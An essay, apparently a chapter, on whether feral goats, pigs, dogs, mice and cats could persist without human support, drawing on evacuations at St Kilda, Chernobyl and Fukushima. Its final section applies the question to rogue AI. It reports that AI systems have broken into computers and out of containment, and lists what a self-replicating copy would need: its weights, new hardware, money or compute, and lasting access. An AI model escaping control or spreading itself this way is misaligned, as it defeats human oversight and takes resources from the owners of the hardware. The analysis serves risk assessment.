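Australia has far more feral goats than any of these islands. Most live in the rangelands, the dry grazing country inland of the farming belt, especially in western New South Wales. They descend from goats that settlers, miners and railway workers brought for milk and meat, and from goats kept in failed attempts to farm them for their hair. Aerial surveys put the rangeland population at about 1.4 million in 1997, a little over 4 million in 2008 and about 3.3 million in 2010. The population grew by about 10% a year between 1997 and 2008, although graziers were sending large numbers of goats to slaughter. Numbers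 fall in drought and when the price of goat meat is high, so any single count soon goes out of date.

These goats don't need newcomers from farms to maintain their numbers, which grew even while people were removing far more goats than could have escaped. Some graziers now fence in wild goats and sell them regularly, which makes it hard to separate feral goats from farmed ones, but those on the open range still choose their own mates and raise their own kids.

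Water is a more likely form of hidden support. Before Europeans came, much of this country had no permanent water away from the rivers and a few rocky springs. Graziers have since dug earth tanks and drilled bores for sheep and cattle, and little land in much of the sheep country is now more than 10 kilometres from water. Feral goats drink from the same tanks. In summer, when the leaves are dry, many of the goats probably could not stay where they are without this water.

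Turning off the water would not easily show whether feral goats depend on it. Managers of some national parks have closed or fenced old tanks, but a thirsty goat can walk several kilometres to a neighbour's tank. If goats then disappear from the park, they may have moved rather than died, as Barcelona's pigeons may have done. A proper test would have to close the water through a hot summer over an area too wide for a goat to cross, and graziers would be unlikely to agree to that.

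Results with dingoes have been much clearer. For more than a century, sheep farmers have poisoned, shot and trapped dingoes, and a fence over 5,000 kilometres long keeps them out of the south-east of the continent. Goats are numerous on the sheep side and scarce through much of the cattle country on the other side, where graziers tolerate more dingoes. Both sides have tanks and bores, so water alone doesn't explain where goats live, although the two sides also differ in rainfall, vegetation and the amount of rocky ground.

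An experiment on Townshend Island, off the coast of Queensland, avoided most of these differences. In 1993 managers released 16 dingoes there to control a few thousand goats, and within a few years only a handful of goats remained. Goats have fewer places to escape to on an island than on the mainland, so dingoes would probably not do as well everywhere. But the result shows that they can push λ far below 1 on land that had supported thousands of goats.

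If people left the rangelands, goats would lose their artificial water and their protection from dingoes within a few years, and each loss would make the other worse. As tanks silted up and pumps stopped, the goats would have to gather at the few natural waterholes, where dingoes also drink. Most herds on the flat, dry plains would probably die out, which would put them in the middle row of the growth model, among the populations sustained by subsidy. Goats in steep ranges with permanent springs would have a good chance of surviving, because they can escape uphill and don't have to walk far to drink. The species would remain, but its numbers would fall from millions to a much smaller total.

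### Pigs among farms and hunters

The United States has more than six million feral pigs in at least 35 states, according to its Department of Agriculture. In the early 1980s they lived in fewer than 20. Spanish expeditions brought the first pigs to the south-east in the sixteenth century, farmers then let pigs roam the woods for centuries, and hunters later imported wild boar from Europe. Australia has about 3.2 million feral pigs, with a plausible range of 2.4 to 4 million, according to an estimate published in 2020. An older estimate of 13.5 million had such a wide margin of error that comparing the two does little to show whether numbers have fallen.

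Pigs in both countries eat maize, rice, peanuts, sorghum and sugar cane, costing farmers a great deal of money. A field of maize certainly lets more pigs live nearby and probably lets young sows breed sooner. Pig populations in places without maize help show whether pigs need it.

Great Smoky Mountains National Park, in Tennessee and North Carolina, is one of them. Boar that escaped from a private game reserve around 1920 spread into the park a few decades later. The park has hardly any crops, and nobody may hunt there, so the pigs live mainly on acorns, roots and small animals. They breed well after a heavy acorn crop and poorly after a thin one. Park staff have removed more than 10,000 pigs since 1959 without eliminating the population. The comparison isn't perfect, because hunters on the land outside may feed pigs or release new ones.

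In northern Australia, pigs are abundant on the tropical floodplains and on Cape York, where farms are few and dingoes are common. Dingoes kill piglets there and may hold numbers down, but they have not eliminated the pigs the way they eliminated the goats on Townshend Island. A grown pig is dangerous to a dingo, and a sow can lose most of a litter and still replace herself. Pigs in the dry inland are more like the rangeland goats. They live along rivers and around stock tanks, and without the tanks they would probably survive only along the rivers.

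Hunters in Texas and much of the South also feed pigs, usually by accident, when they put out corn to attract deer. The corn adds food in winter, when acorns run short. Nobody has stopped the feeding across a whole region, so how much it adds to the pig population is a guess. Pigs survive winters in the Smokies without the corn, so stopping the feeding in Texas would probably leave fewer pigs there, but not eliminate them.

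People have helped feral pigs most by moving them by vehicle. In 1999 Tennessee, where pigs lived mainly in some eastern counties, tried to reduce their numbers by opening a year-round hunting season with no kill limit. By 2011 pigs had turned up in most of the state's counties, in scattered pockets too far apart for them to have spread on foot. The state wildlife agency concluded that people had released pigs to create hunting near home, and it ended the open season. Geneticists have found similar evidence in south-west Australia, where the DNA of some forest pigs matched that of herds too far away for the pigs to have walked from.

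Such a release needs to happen only once. Ten pigs in good habitat with a λ of 1.5 would become about 580 in ten years. If everybody stopped moving pigs tomorrow, new populations would appear much more slowly, but most existing ones would persist.

This would not hold everywhere. On the Canadian prairies, wild boar escaped or were released from farms after the market for their meat collapsed. They survive very cold winters in burrows of reeds and snow, and they eat a lot of grain. Their wild relatives survive similar cold in Siberia, so the winters alone need not kill them, but it is unclear whether they could find enough to eat on the prairies without farms. In the warm, wet forests of the American South, there would be fewer pigs without crops and corn, but the decline might not last, since wild boar became more common on the farmland that people abandoned around Fukushima.

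## What happens to the animals when people leave

An evacuation cuts off food, shelter, protection and the arrival of new animals at about the same time, which a feeding ban or a closed water tank cannot do. Ecologists call such an event a natural experiment because it changes conditions much as a researcher might, although nobody planned it or controls what else changes. Hunters may leave too, wild competitors may move into the empty houses, and officials may come back to shoot the animals. The effects also depend on how completely people leave. All the residents left St Kilda, but thousands of people kept working around Chernobyl, and during the 2020 pandemic city residents left the streets but stayed in their homes.

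### Two mice on St Kilda

St Kilda is a group of small islands 41 miles west of North Uist, in the Outer Hebrides of Scotland. In August 1930 its last 36 inhabitants left at their own request. They had shared the main island, Hirta, with two kinds of mouse. The house mouse lived in the settlement, and the field mouse mainly in the country around it. After the people left, the house mouse died out, but the field mouse survived and moved into the empty houses.

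Nobody had ever domesticated either mouse, so neither was feral. The house mouse shows only that an animal can come to depend on people without being domesticated. Both species probably reached the islands by boat. According to Fair Isle Bird Observatory's *Mice*, biologists once thought the field mice of the Scottish islands had survived there since the Ice Age, but now think that people brought them, perhaps the Vikings. The two species still fared quite differently on the same island after the people left.

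Accounts of how long the St Kilda house mouse survived after the 1930 evacuation range from about two years to eight. The Recently Extinct Species catalogue entry *Mus musculus muralis* gives the last record as August 1931. Tom Harrisson and J. A. Moy-Thomas visited that summer, and the title of their 1933 paper on the mice refers to the animals' "prospects of extinction". The University of St Andrews, which has a specimen in its museum, says that the mouse survived for eight years. Few people looked for mice on St Kilda in the 1930s, so the extinction could have come at any time between the last sighting and the first careful search that found none.

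Wild house mice seldom live much longer than a year. If the last mice died in 1931 or 1932, they may hardly have bred after the people left, which suggests that they starved or froze. If they lasted until 1938, they must have raised several generations without people before dying out from some other cause.

The usual explanation, given in the catalogue entry, is that the house mouse depended so heavily on people for food that it could not support itself without them. The Fair Isle observatory suggests that field mice invaded the house mice's habitat and competed with them, which stopped them from breeding. Evidence from other islands supports a role for competition. House mice live on Auckland Island and on Gough Island, in the South Atlantic, where there are no villages and no field mice. On Fair Isle, where people still live, both species survive.

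The two explanations are compatible. Kitchens and grain stores may have given the house mouse an advantage indoors that it lacked outdoors, protecting it from competition with field mice. If so, its growth rate (λ) fell below 1 without people only because field mice were there. Cats may also have contributed to the decline. Most cottages kept one in the 1870s, and any that stayed behind in 1930 would have lost their scraps and probably hunted more.

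Feral sheep did much better on the same island. In 1932 men moved 107 small, primitive sheep to Hirta from the neighbouring island of Soay, where the breed had long lived. Hirta had room for them because the islanders had taken away their own flocks. Nobody has managed the sheep since. Their numbers swing between roughly 600 and 2,000, and more than half die in the worst winters, but the population soon recovers. They may still benefit a little from the islanders' centuries of manuring the village fields, which left some of the best grazing on Hirta.

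### The dogs of Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in what is now Ukraine. Residents of Pripyat, the town about 3 kilometres away where the station's workers lived, left within 36 hours and had to leave their pets behind. The authorities then sent cleanup workers, known as "liquidators", to kill the pets and the remaining livestock. Nobody knows how many dogs escaped them.

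Several hundred dogs live in the exclusion zone now, but they are a poor test of life without people. The station's other reactors produced electricity until December 2000. Construction crews later spent years building a steel arch over the ruined reactor, and workers still commute by train from Slavutych, a town built to replace Pripyat. *The Chornobyl Dogs* (Tuech, Guillin and colleagues, 2026), a review whose authors include vets and scientists who work with the animals, attributes the dogs' persistence to people feeding and tolerating them, although the rules forbid dogs in the zone. It does not estimate how much of their food comes from workers, or how much came from tourists before the Russian invasion of 2022.

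The dogs' locations suggest that people matter a great deal. The evacuated land on both sides of the border with Belarus covers about 4,300 square kilometres, but the known groups live around the power station and Pripyat, in the partly inhabited city of Chernobyl, and at checkpoints. Wolves are common in the rest of the zone. The dogs' known distribution could partly reflect where vets hold their clinics, since a pack that avoided people altogether might never be recorded.

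In 2023, Spatola and colleagues published the first detailed genetic study of the Chernobyl dogs, using DNA from 302 of them, including some in Slavutych. They found about 15 family groups and two main populations, one at the power station and in Pripyat, the other in Chernobyl city, some 16 kilometres away. The dogs have shepherd-type ancestry and signs of recent breeding with modern purebreds. Some newcomers have bred with them, so they are not descended only from the pets of 1986.

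Researchers later investigated why the two populations differ so much. F_ST, a measure of genetic difference, is 0 when two populations have the same gene frequencies and 1 when they have no gene variants in common. *Evidence of Selective Response in the Free-Breeding Dog Population in Chornobyl* (Dillon, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports an F_ST of 0.039 between the station's dogs and the city's. The F_ST between the city's dogs and dogs on Isabela, in the Galápagos, is the same. Earlier research had found no raised mutation rate, so radiation-induced mutations don't explain the difference between the station's dogs and the city's. Dillon and colleagues found over 100 stretches of DNA where natural selection may have favoured particular variants at the station, many of them near genes involved in DNA repair, immunity and cancer. They can't show that radiation caused this, because the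 dogs are also exposed to heavy metals, disease and hard winters.

For the question of persistence, the useful part is what F_ST implies about newcomers. A standard approximation is

F_ST ≈ 1/(4M + 1)

where M is the number of newcomers that breed in each generation. An F_ST of 0.039 gives an M of about six. Even at one generation every two years, that is only three dogs a year among several hundred, enough to cover a yearly deficit of about 1%. The formula assumes that the populations have exchanged dogs at a steady rate for a long time, which these have not. Dillon and colleagues also set aside nine of their 72 unrelated dogs because each matched the other location's population, so there is more movement than the figure suggests. Still, the station's dogs had probably been replacing themselves for decades, mostly through their own births.

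Tuech and colleagues describe the same pattern from their clinical work. The dogs bred heavily before the sterilisation programme began in 2017, and many litters died of disease, hunger, cold and injury. Feeding improved the females' condition, and they bred more readily. The dogs therefore fit the middle row of the growth model better than the Abruzzo dogs do. They could maintain their numbers with human food, but nobody has seen whether they could without it.

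The dogs' DNA may also show an effect of the 1986 disaster. Dillon and colleagues inferred past numbers of breeding animals from how DNA variants occur together, and found a decline at the station beginning 35 to 40 generations ago. They link this to the disaster and the killing of pets. The date is doubtful because the samples come from 2018 and 2019, and fitting 35 generations into 33 years would require mothers to average about 11 months old when they gave birth. At two years per generation, the decline would have started around 1950. The method may be accurate only to within a few decades, in which case the result neither supports nor rules out a population crash after the evacuation.

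Counts of the dogs are just as uncertain. *Population dynamics and genome-wide selection scan for dogs in Chernobyl*, also from 2023, reports over 500 around the station and the city. Manual surveys in spring 2017 suggested nearly 1,000 near the station alone, but the surveyors warned that no accurate estimate existed. The war interrupted feeding and veterinary care in 2022, which might have shown how much the dogs need them, but nobody knew how many dogs there were beforehand.

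Tuech and colleagues report that vets in a programme run by the charity Clean Futures Fund have since sterilised nearly all of the established dogs. Feeding and treatment continue, and many of the dogs are now more than ten years old. Since 2022 other dogs have arrived from evacuated villages and areas near the fighting, and these newcomers make up most of the animals that can still breed. If there are still dogs at the power station in 20 years, most will probably descend from the newcomers rather than from the pets of Pripyat.

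Grazing animals needed less help from people in the Chernobyl Exclusion Zone. Conservationists released about 30 Przewalski's horses there in the late 1990s, and roughly 150 lived there two decades later. These horses are also feral, because they descend from the domesticated horses of the Botai culture.

### Pigs at Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan. The government ordered 164,845 people to leave, first from within 20 kilometres and then from contaminated land up to 40 kilometres to the north-west. Farmers had to leave their livestock behind, and some of the pigs escaped into areas where wild boar already lived. Domestic pigs and wild boar are the same species and can interbreed.

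Accounts differ widely on how many pigs escaped. *Introgression dynamics from invasive pigs into wild boar* (Anderson, Negishi and colleagues, 2021) gives a figure of about 30,000 released pigs, whereas The Independent's *Radioactive pig-boar hybrids are thriving in Fukushima after nuclear disaster* reports a small number. Farms inside the 20-kilometre zone had held about 30,000 pigs, but many starved in their pens and officials killed remaining livestock from May 2011, so probably far fewer lived wild.

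Anderson and colleagues tested 191 animals that hunters and trappers had caught in or near the evacuated zone between 2015 and 2018. All of them looked like ordinary wild boar. The team used two kinds of DNA. Mitochondrial DNA passes only from mother to young, so it can reveal a pig far back in the female line. Nuclear DNA comes from both parents, and 24 markers in it gave an estimate of how much of each animal's ancestry was pig. By one test or the other, 31 of the animals (16%) were hybrids:

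| Distance from the power station | Boar tested | Hybrids | Share that were hybrids | Average pig ancestry of the hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 km | 149 | 24 | 16% | 10% |
| 20–40 km | 24 | 6 | 25% | 2% |
| Over 40 km | 18 | 1 | 6% | Too low to measure |

Hybrids were no more common in the inner zone than elsewhere in the sample. About three-quarters of them came from there, a figure that reports on the study often repeat, but so did 78% of the animals tested. The amount of pig ancestry in each hybrid did fall with distance, which fits the team's view that pigs and boar first mixed near the abandoned farms and that their descendants then spread outwards.

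Pig ancestry also fell with time. Among hybrids identified by nuclear markers, five born in 2016 averaged 27% pig ancestry, and five born in 2018 averaged 21%. These groups are small, but a decline is expected if hybrids mate with boar, because each such mating halves the pig ancestry. The young of a pig and a boar are half pig, and after five more generations of mating with boar, their descendants are about 1.6% pig. The markers reliably detected hybrids only down to about an eighth pig, so the team probably missed some with less.

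Dilution alone does not remove pig DNA from a boar population. If a hybrid has two young that survive to breed, each carries half of its parent's pig DNA, so the total stays the same but is spread over more animals. Averaged over all 191 boar, pig ancestry was only about 1.3%, and it could stay near that level for a long time. Anderson and colleagues expect the pig genes to disappear eventually. That would happen only if the genes were harmful, boar without them kept moving in, or chance removed them.

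A second analysis of the same samples, published in January 2026, extends the reasoning but not the period of observation. Fukushima University's *Like Mother, Like Boar* (2026) explains that domestic sows can breed all year, while wild boar usually breed once a year. If females descended from sows kept the faster cycle, their line would pass through generations more quickly and lose its nuclear pig DNA sooner. According to Hindustan Times' *In 2011, Fukushima’s nuclear evacuation left farm pigs behind*, hybrids with a pig in the female line averaged 3% pig ancestry in their nuclear DNA, against 14% in hybrids descended from boar mothers. The analysis placed 21 of the 31 hybrids more than five generations after the first cross.

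The way the team identified hybrids could produce much of this gap without any difference in breeding speed. A boar with a pig's mitochondrial DNA counts as a hybrid even if its nuclear DNA looks entirely like a boar's, as it did in 16 of 18 cases. A boar without it counts only if its nuclear DNA shows pig ancestry. The second group therefore leaves out every animal whose pig ancestry has become too faint to detect, so its average pig ancestry is bound to be higher. Some of the faintest ancestry might also date from farm pigs that escaped before 2011. None of the 42 boar caught in neighbouring prefectures before the accident had detectable pig ancestry, which counts against this, but the team had no pre-accident samples from the evacuated zone.

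The pigs seem to have died out as a population but left some of their genes in the wild boar. Anderson and colleagues conclude that most of the pigs failed to establish themselves in the wild. They tested only animals that looked like boar, so their sample could not have included a surviving herd of pigs. But a herd living among so many boar would have kept producing half-pig young, and only one of the tested animals, born in 2016, had about 51% pig ancestry. Its birth means that at least one pig, or a pair of mixed parents, was probably still breeding around five years after the accident.

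The prefecture's estimates of its wild boar population rose from 49,000 in 2014 to 62,000 in 2018, about 6% a year, despite official culls. The boar could feed in abandoned fields, few people disturbed them, and wolves had long been extinct in Japan. The absence of people explains this growth far better than pig breeding does, because the population has so little pig ancestry. Kaneko, who led the 2026 analysis, says pig breeding contributed to how fast pig genes spread and were diluted.

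Domestic pigs can live without farmers, and have done so for two centuries on Auckland Island, which had no wild boar. At Fukushima the escaped pigs had to compete with boar that already knew the area, and when pigs mated with boar, their young became part of the boar population. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the pigs might have succeeded in a place with fewer boar. As on St Kilda, the animals that had lived off people lost out where a close relative was already living without them.

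### Cities in lockdown

The 2020 lockdowns were far more widespread than any evacuation, but they reduced human activity much less. Singapore closed most workplaces and banned eating out from 7 April to 1 June, although people could still buy takeaway meals. Researchers there compared how feral pigeons and three other town birds foraged before and during the restrictions, and found that the birds changed how they got their food. This is useful evidence of flexibility, since a pigeon that could eat only food left on café tables would go hungry within days.

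A count from those weeks is much weaker evidence of whether the birds could persist. As in Barcelona, missing pigeons may only have moved, and births and deaths hardly had time to show. Singapore's restrictions lasted eight weeks, and even Melbourne's second lockdown, one of the longest, lasted only about 16. The pigeons at St Matthew's in Basel waited about 67 days between clutches even when food was plentiful, longer than Singapore's restrictions lasted. At the 30% yearly death rate assumed in the Barcelona example, a population that raised no young would be only about 5% smaller after eight weeks, and pigeon counts can easily vary by more than that from one morning to the next. After four years without young, about 76% would be gone.

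Some people also replaced the food that others had stopped dropping. In April 2020 Turkey's interior ministry told local authorities to feed street animals while residents stayed at home. Elsewhere, people who could still go out or who had a balcony kept feeding birds. The pigeons could still feed at bins, rubbish tips, grain stores and farm fields throughout.

Testing whether a population can survive without people takes longer for longer-lived animals. House mice could die out on St Kilda within a few years, but a dog that vets sterilised at Chernobyl in 2017 may still be alive.

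## How much of feral persistence depends on people

After people left St Kilda, the sheep there multiplied and the house mice died out. In the evacuated parts of Fukushima, escaped pigs left little behind except a few genes in the wild boar. A single percentage for how far feral animals depend on people would hide such differences. Researchers have published enough numbers to attempt an estimate for Italy's dogs and Australia's cats, and the two results are nearly opposite.

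### Italy's feral tenth

About a tenth of the roughly 800,000 free-roaming dogs in Italy's 1981 census were feral. People sustained the rest, and if every feral group was like the one in Abruzzo, whose births did not make up for its deaths, people sustained the feral dogs too.

The range of 90% to 100% may be too narrow, because the lower figure rests on the untested assumption that no stray could have lived any other way. The total is also doubtful. Boitani and colleagues say that a survey published in 2000 confirmed the census. In the same year, Genovesi used interviews with 2,903 families in the countryside and in towns of under 30,000 people to estimate, in *Impact of Free Ranging Dogs on Wildlife in Italy*, that these areas had 6.1 million owned dogs. Of these, 1.21 million roamed at least part of the time, which is about 50% more than the whole 1981 figure, even without strays and feral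 dogs. The two numbers may measure different things, since an owner might report a dog that gets out for an hour a day and a census might miss it. If there were still 80,000 feral dogs, they made up at most about 6% of the total.

The supply of newcomers was probably growing too. Genovesi estimated that the number of owned dogs was rising by about 5% a year and that owners had neutered only about one female in six. Vets and managers told him that abandonment seemed to be increasing, partly because owners know that a 1991 law forbids killing captured dogs. Local authorities have to keep captured dogs for life, and many had stopped catching them because of the cost. So even if Italy had more feral dogs by 2000, that would not necessarily mean that more of their pups were surviving.

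### How much one pack can show

The upper figure of 100% comes from a single group of dogs. If half of Italy's feral groups could replace their losses through births, a researcher who picked one group at random would have an even chance of picking one that could not. By the usual 5% standard, finding one group that cannot replace its losses rules out only the claim that more than 95% of groups can.

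The Abruzzo group was chosen because it was truly feral, not at random. That probably makes its failure to sustain itself a little more telling, because such dogs seem more likely to persist without people than a pack that still takes handouts. But feral dogs as a whole might persist even if most groups fail. A few packs in good valleys could produce enough surplus young to sustain many failing ones, as sources do for sinks in Pulliam's theory.

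The sex ratio of feral dogs at the New Mexico dump gives the Abruzzo result some support that doesn't depend on counting dead pups. Daniels and Bekoff found about 3.5 females per male among these dogs, but three males per female among free-roaming dogs in the nearby community. The dogs that people abandoned included two females for every male. Litters contain roughly equal numbers of each sex, so a population that grew from its own births should be fairly balanced unless males die or leave sooner. The feral ratio is closer to what abandonment would produce. The sample is very small, though. If the ratio means seven females and two males among the nine adults, chance alone would produce at least that many females about one time in eleven.

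The two studies give good reason to doubt that feral dogs in settled country generally sustain themselves, but they can't support a precise figure for 80,000 dogs. Boitani and Ciucci also suggest that the mix of breeds in a feral group may affect how it lives, though data from one group can't show how much.

### Australia's cats, in the bush and in town

Feral cats are a useful check because Australian researchers have estimated separately how many live near people and how many don't. In *Enumerating a continental-scale threat*, Legge, Murphy and colleagues (2016) collected 91 local estimates of cat density in fairly natural habitat. They used rainfall, temperature, tree cover, ruggedness and the presence of foxes to predict the density in each square kilometre of that habitat, with an adjustment for small islands. For towns, rubbish dumps and intensive farms, they multiplied the area by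 typical cat densities, and the number of food-rich sites by a typical colony size.

| | Estimated feral cats | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Natural habitat, all conditions | 2.07 million | 1.40–3.45 million |
| Natural habitat, after dry periods | 1.39 million | 0.98–2.17 million |
| Natural habitat, after wet periods | 5.56 million | 2.51–10.91 million |
| Towns, dumps and intensive farms | 0.71 million | 0.07–2.56 million |

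By the central estimates, 74% of Australia's feral cats live in natural habitat, or 66% after dry periods and 89% after wet ones. At the extremes of the estimated ranges, the share could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. The town figure is weaker because it rests on ten density estimates and 35 colony sizes, many from other countries. According to *StrayCare Metro* (2026), a study of cat neutering, the number of unowned cats around people in Australia is unknown, with estimates from 0.7 to 2 million. The study also excludes any cat that depends on people from its definition of feral.

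Cats in natural habitat might still need newcomers from towns. Legge and colleagues cite genetic evidence that town and bush cats interbreed, and call the division between them artificial. But towns could not supply the increase after rain. The estimate for natural habitat is about 4.2 million cats higher in wet conditions than in dry, an increase six times the number of cats in all the towns, dumps and intensive farms. Even at the highest estimate of their number, moving all of these cats to the bush would provide only three-fifths of the increase. The rest must come from births in the bush, where rodents and rabbits multiply after rain.

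The wet and dry figures come from a model, not from counts of the same cats in successive years, but researchers have recorded more than tenfold swings in cat numbers at single sites. These swings show that the growth rate (λ) of bush cats is well above 1 in good years. Cats may still vanish from some deserts in long droughts and return later, but most of those returning would probably come from other parts of the bush, because much of the interior is very far from any town.

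Some bush cats also receive subsidies. "Natural habitat" covers over 99% of the country, including sheep and cattle stations. Legge and colleagues found no consistent difference in cat density inside and outside conservation reserves, which suggests that ordinary grazing land supports few extra cats. However, they counted some lightly grazed land as reserve, which makes the comparison less clear. Rabbits, which people introduced, would remain if people left.

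If everyone left Australia, its feral cat population would fall by about a quarter, and the remaining 2 million or so would persist. The loss would come from towns, dumps and intensive farms, which cover about 54,000 square kilometres and now hold 710,000 cats. At the average bush density of 0.27 cats per square kilometre, that land would hold about 14,500. By the same kind of estimate, Italy's free-roaming dogs would decline by 90% to 100%.

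### How many dogs?

Estimates of the world's dog population differ by hundreds of millions, and estimates of how many roam differ even more. WellBeing International's *Global Dog Populations*, a letter from an animal-welfare organisation, gives about 800 million dogs, including about 300 million street dogs. *The Effectiveness of Dog Population Management* (2019), a systematic review, puts the total at around 700 million and the free-roaming share at about 75%, or 525 million. *Estimation of free-roaming dog populations using Google Street View* (2025) cites the highest figures, with more than 990 million dogs in total and about 700 million roaming.

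Part of the gap comes from definitions. WellBeing International separates private dogs, whose movements someone at least partly controls, from street dogs, whose movements nobody controls. A pet that goes out alone in the afternoon could count as either. The organisation rejects the claim that 85% of dogs live on the street, and reports that households regard many street dogs as their own and give them some care.

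Most dogs have an owner. *Reproductive Control in Dogs with Emphasis on Anti-GnRH Immunocastration* (2025) puts the total dog population at 700 to 900 million and says that fewer than 10% are truly ownerless, which means fewer than 90 million. *Dog Ecology and Demographics in Several Areas in the Philippines* (2022) cites growing evidence that roaming dogs mostly have owners and live on food that people give them rather than on garbage. Dogs in Gokwe also had owners but found most of their own food, though that food still came from people.

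### Six animals compared

No comparable world estimates exist for the other animals. *Global Strategies for Population Management of Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* (2020) cites a 2009 figure of about 600 million cats, but this includes pets and is now widely regarded as far too low. Only local counts exist for pigeons and chickens. In the table below, a population that "would carry on" keeps roughly its present numbers, and one that "would shrink" survives at a clearly lower level. The last column is a judgement from the evidence and assumes that people leave permanently.

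| Animal | Estimated number | Main human support | Strongest evidence | If people left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 300–700 million free-roaming worldwide | Food and newcomers | Village dogs in Zimbabwe got 88% of their food from people or livestock; births did not replace deaths in the Abruzzo group | Most populations would vanish; dingoes would carry on |
| Pigeons | 5,000–8,000 in Basel (2016); no world figure | Spilt grain, dropped food and ledges | One Basel colony raised less than half as many young after the port closed | City flocks would shrink; unknown whether they would last |
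| Chickens | No reliable figure | Tolerance, and food in towns | Flocks live in Kauai's forests, far from food waste | Kauai's forest birds would carry on; the fate of town flocks is unknown |
| Cats | 2.1–6.3 million in Australia | Waste in towns, at dumps and on farms | Bush cats increase after rain by more than towns could supply | Would shrink by about a quarter in Australia |
| Goats | 3.3 million in Australia's rangelands (2010) | Water, and control of dingoes | Herds multiplied on uninhabited islands in the Galápagos | Rangeland herds would shrink; many island herds would carry on |
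| Pigs | Over 6 million in the United States, 3.2 million in Australia | Crops, deer corn and transport | Pigs have lived on Auckland Island for two centuries | Would shrink near farms; would carry on in wet forests and on large islands |

The strongest evidence for goats and pigs comes from isolated populations, and the strongest for pigeons comes from the loss of a food source. Dogs are the most numerous of the six animals, among those that have been counted, but the evidence for them is the least direct because it comes mainly from observing dogs that people were still feeding.

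### Individuals, populations or species

The table doesn't reduce to one percentage, because the result depends on what gets counted.

By number of individuals, almost all free-roaming animals appear to depend on people, though the proportion varies with whether owned dogs are counted. The pigs, goats and bush cats above total about 15 million. Assuming all of them could live without people, which is an overstatement for the rangeland goats, they make up 2% of the total if there are 700 million free-roaming dogs, or 5% if there are 300 million. If only ownerless dogs are counted, of which there are at most 90 million, the independent share rises to at least 14%.

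The total also leaves out pigeons, chickens and all cats outside Australia. Legge and colleagues cite estimates of 30 million to 100 million feral cats in the United States, and the best-supported estimate drew on just five studies. The 70 million difference between the lowest and highest estimates is more than five times the number of goats and pigs in the total.

Counting populations rather than animals gives the 900 or so pigs on Auckland Island the same weight as all the street dogs of Bangalore. That seems to suit the question of persistence better, since a population either lasts or doesn't, but it requires deciding where one population ends and the next begins. Village dogs across a whole district may breed together, and so may cats across much of Australia. Goat herds on separate islands are easy to tell apart, so they make up a large share of any list.

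How often feral herds seem to persist without people also depends on when they are counted. In the earlier table for the Auckland Islands, three of the nine releases of goats and pigs produced populations that lasted until the present or until people removed the animals. Only four of the nine populations were alive in 1900, and three of those lasted, so an observer who listed the herds that year would have concluded that feral herds there usually manage without people.

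Up to five of the six species can live independently of people, but counting species overstates how common independence is. Cats, goats and pigs all have populations that live with almost no help from people, or did until hunters killed them. Kauai's forest chickens probably do too. Dogs qualify if dingoes count as feral, or if the packs on Isabela did not need newcomers from its settlements. Only pigeons lack a good case. Their wild ancestors nest on cliffs, and some feral pigeons have moved back to sea cliffs, but many of those birds can still fly to farmland to feed. One independent population is enough for a species to count, so dogs could qualify because of dingoes alone, even though most of the world's hundreds of millions of dogs live on scraps and handouts.

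### Need or preference?

Animals may gather around people simply because food is easy to get there. If so, the crowds at dumps and bakeries show only what the animals prefer, and they would find other food if that supply disappeared. Clustering data can't rule this out. Solitary cats in Australia's towns live at about 30 times the density of cats in the bush, which we would expect whether they needed the food or merely preferred it.

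Some evidence supports the objection. Genovesi cites a study from the French Alps in which dogs caused about 30% of recorded deer deaths and 92% of deaths among mouflon, a kind of wild sheep. Dogs in Italy also kill roe deer, red deer and wild boar. Many dogs can hunt large animals, but when a dog that is fed at home kills a deer, that doesn't show it could live on deer, much less raise pups on them through a winter.

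The objection also treats a population as if it were one animal. A colony at a dump could not exist without it, even though each cat may only prefer to live there. A typical cat colony at an Australian dump or intensive farm has 26 cats on about a fifth of a square kilometre. Any one of them could perhaps live by hunting in the bush, but at the average bush density all 26 would need about 96 square kilometres, and other cats already live there. Supporting every town, dump and farm cat at that density would take a third of Australia.

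The only ways to learn how many animals would remain without human support are to remove it or to study animals that have long lived without it. Basel's port closure and the goat islands are partial tests of this kind, but they are of little use for predicting what would happen on a street in Bangalore.

The closest thing to a large removal test for dogs took place in the United States. According to WellBeing International, about 25% of American dogs lived on the street in the 1960s, and street dogs are now very rare. Over the same period, owners took much closer control of their dogs, which must have cut the number of newcomers, while Americans kept throwing away plenty of food. If street dogs had easily replaced themselves by living on that waste, keeping pets at home would not have been enough to clear the streets. But cities also caught and killed large numbers of dogs, so nobody can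 tell how much of the decline came from having fewer newcomers and how much came from dog catchers.

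## Rogue AI running on computers that people own and maintain

A rogue AI is an AI system that runs and acts without the authority of any person or organisation. Most of the concern is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can now also work as agents that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. Such a model consists of its weights, a very large file of numbers that determines how it processes information, and the software that runs them. It needs computers to run, and people own, power and repair those computers. A rogue AI today would therefore depend on people in some sense, as village dogs do, but it is less clear what kind of dependence this would be and how easily people could end it.

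The definition leaves out some alarming cases. A model that helps a criminal write fraudulent emails is not rogue, because it does what its user wants. Nor is a system that breaks the rules while its developer is still running it, much as a farm dog that kills a neighbour's sheep may still live with its owner. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, distinguishes breaking into other computers, breaking out of containment, escaping fully, and infiltrating an organisation from inside. By October 2026 AI systems had done the first two, while full escape and infiltration remained hypothetical. With no rogue population to observe, the evidence comes from tests of separate skills and from arguments about costs.

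### What a copy would need

AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute, identifies four abilities that a model would need to spread without help. It must obtain its own weights, install itself on new computers, acquire money or computing power, and keep its access to those computers. To go on running, each copy would also need electricity, working hardware and a network connection. Most of these needs have a rough counterpart among the supports of feral animals:

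| What a copy needs | Closest animal support | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and computing time, bought or stolen | Food | An animal without food dies, but anyone who has the file can restart a copy that lost power |
| Hardware | Shelter | A pigeon on a ledge leaves the building usable, but a copy that fills a chip's memory displaces other users |
| Network access | Open ground between food and shelter | A copy can run without a connection but can hardly earn money or spread |
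| Weights that people leak or release | Newcomers | An abandoned dog is one dog, but one leaked file can become any number of copies |
| Weak security and policing | Safety from predators | A leopard that catches one dog tells nobody about the rest, but an investigator can warn every other owner |
| Repairs | None | Animals heal and raise young to replace themselves, but chips do neither |

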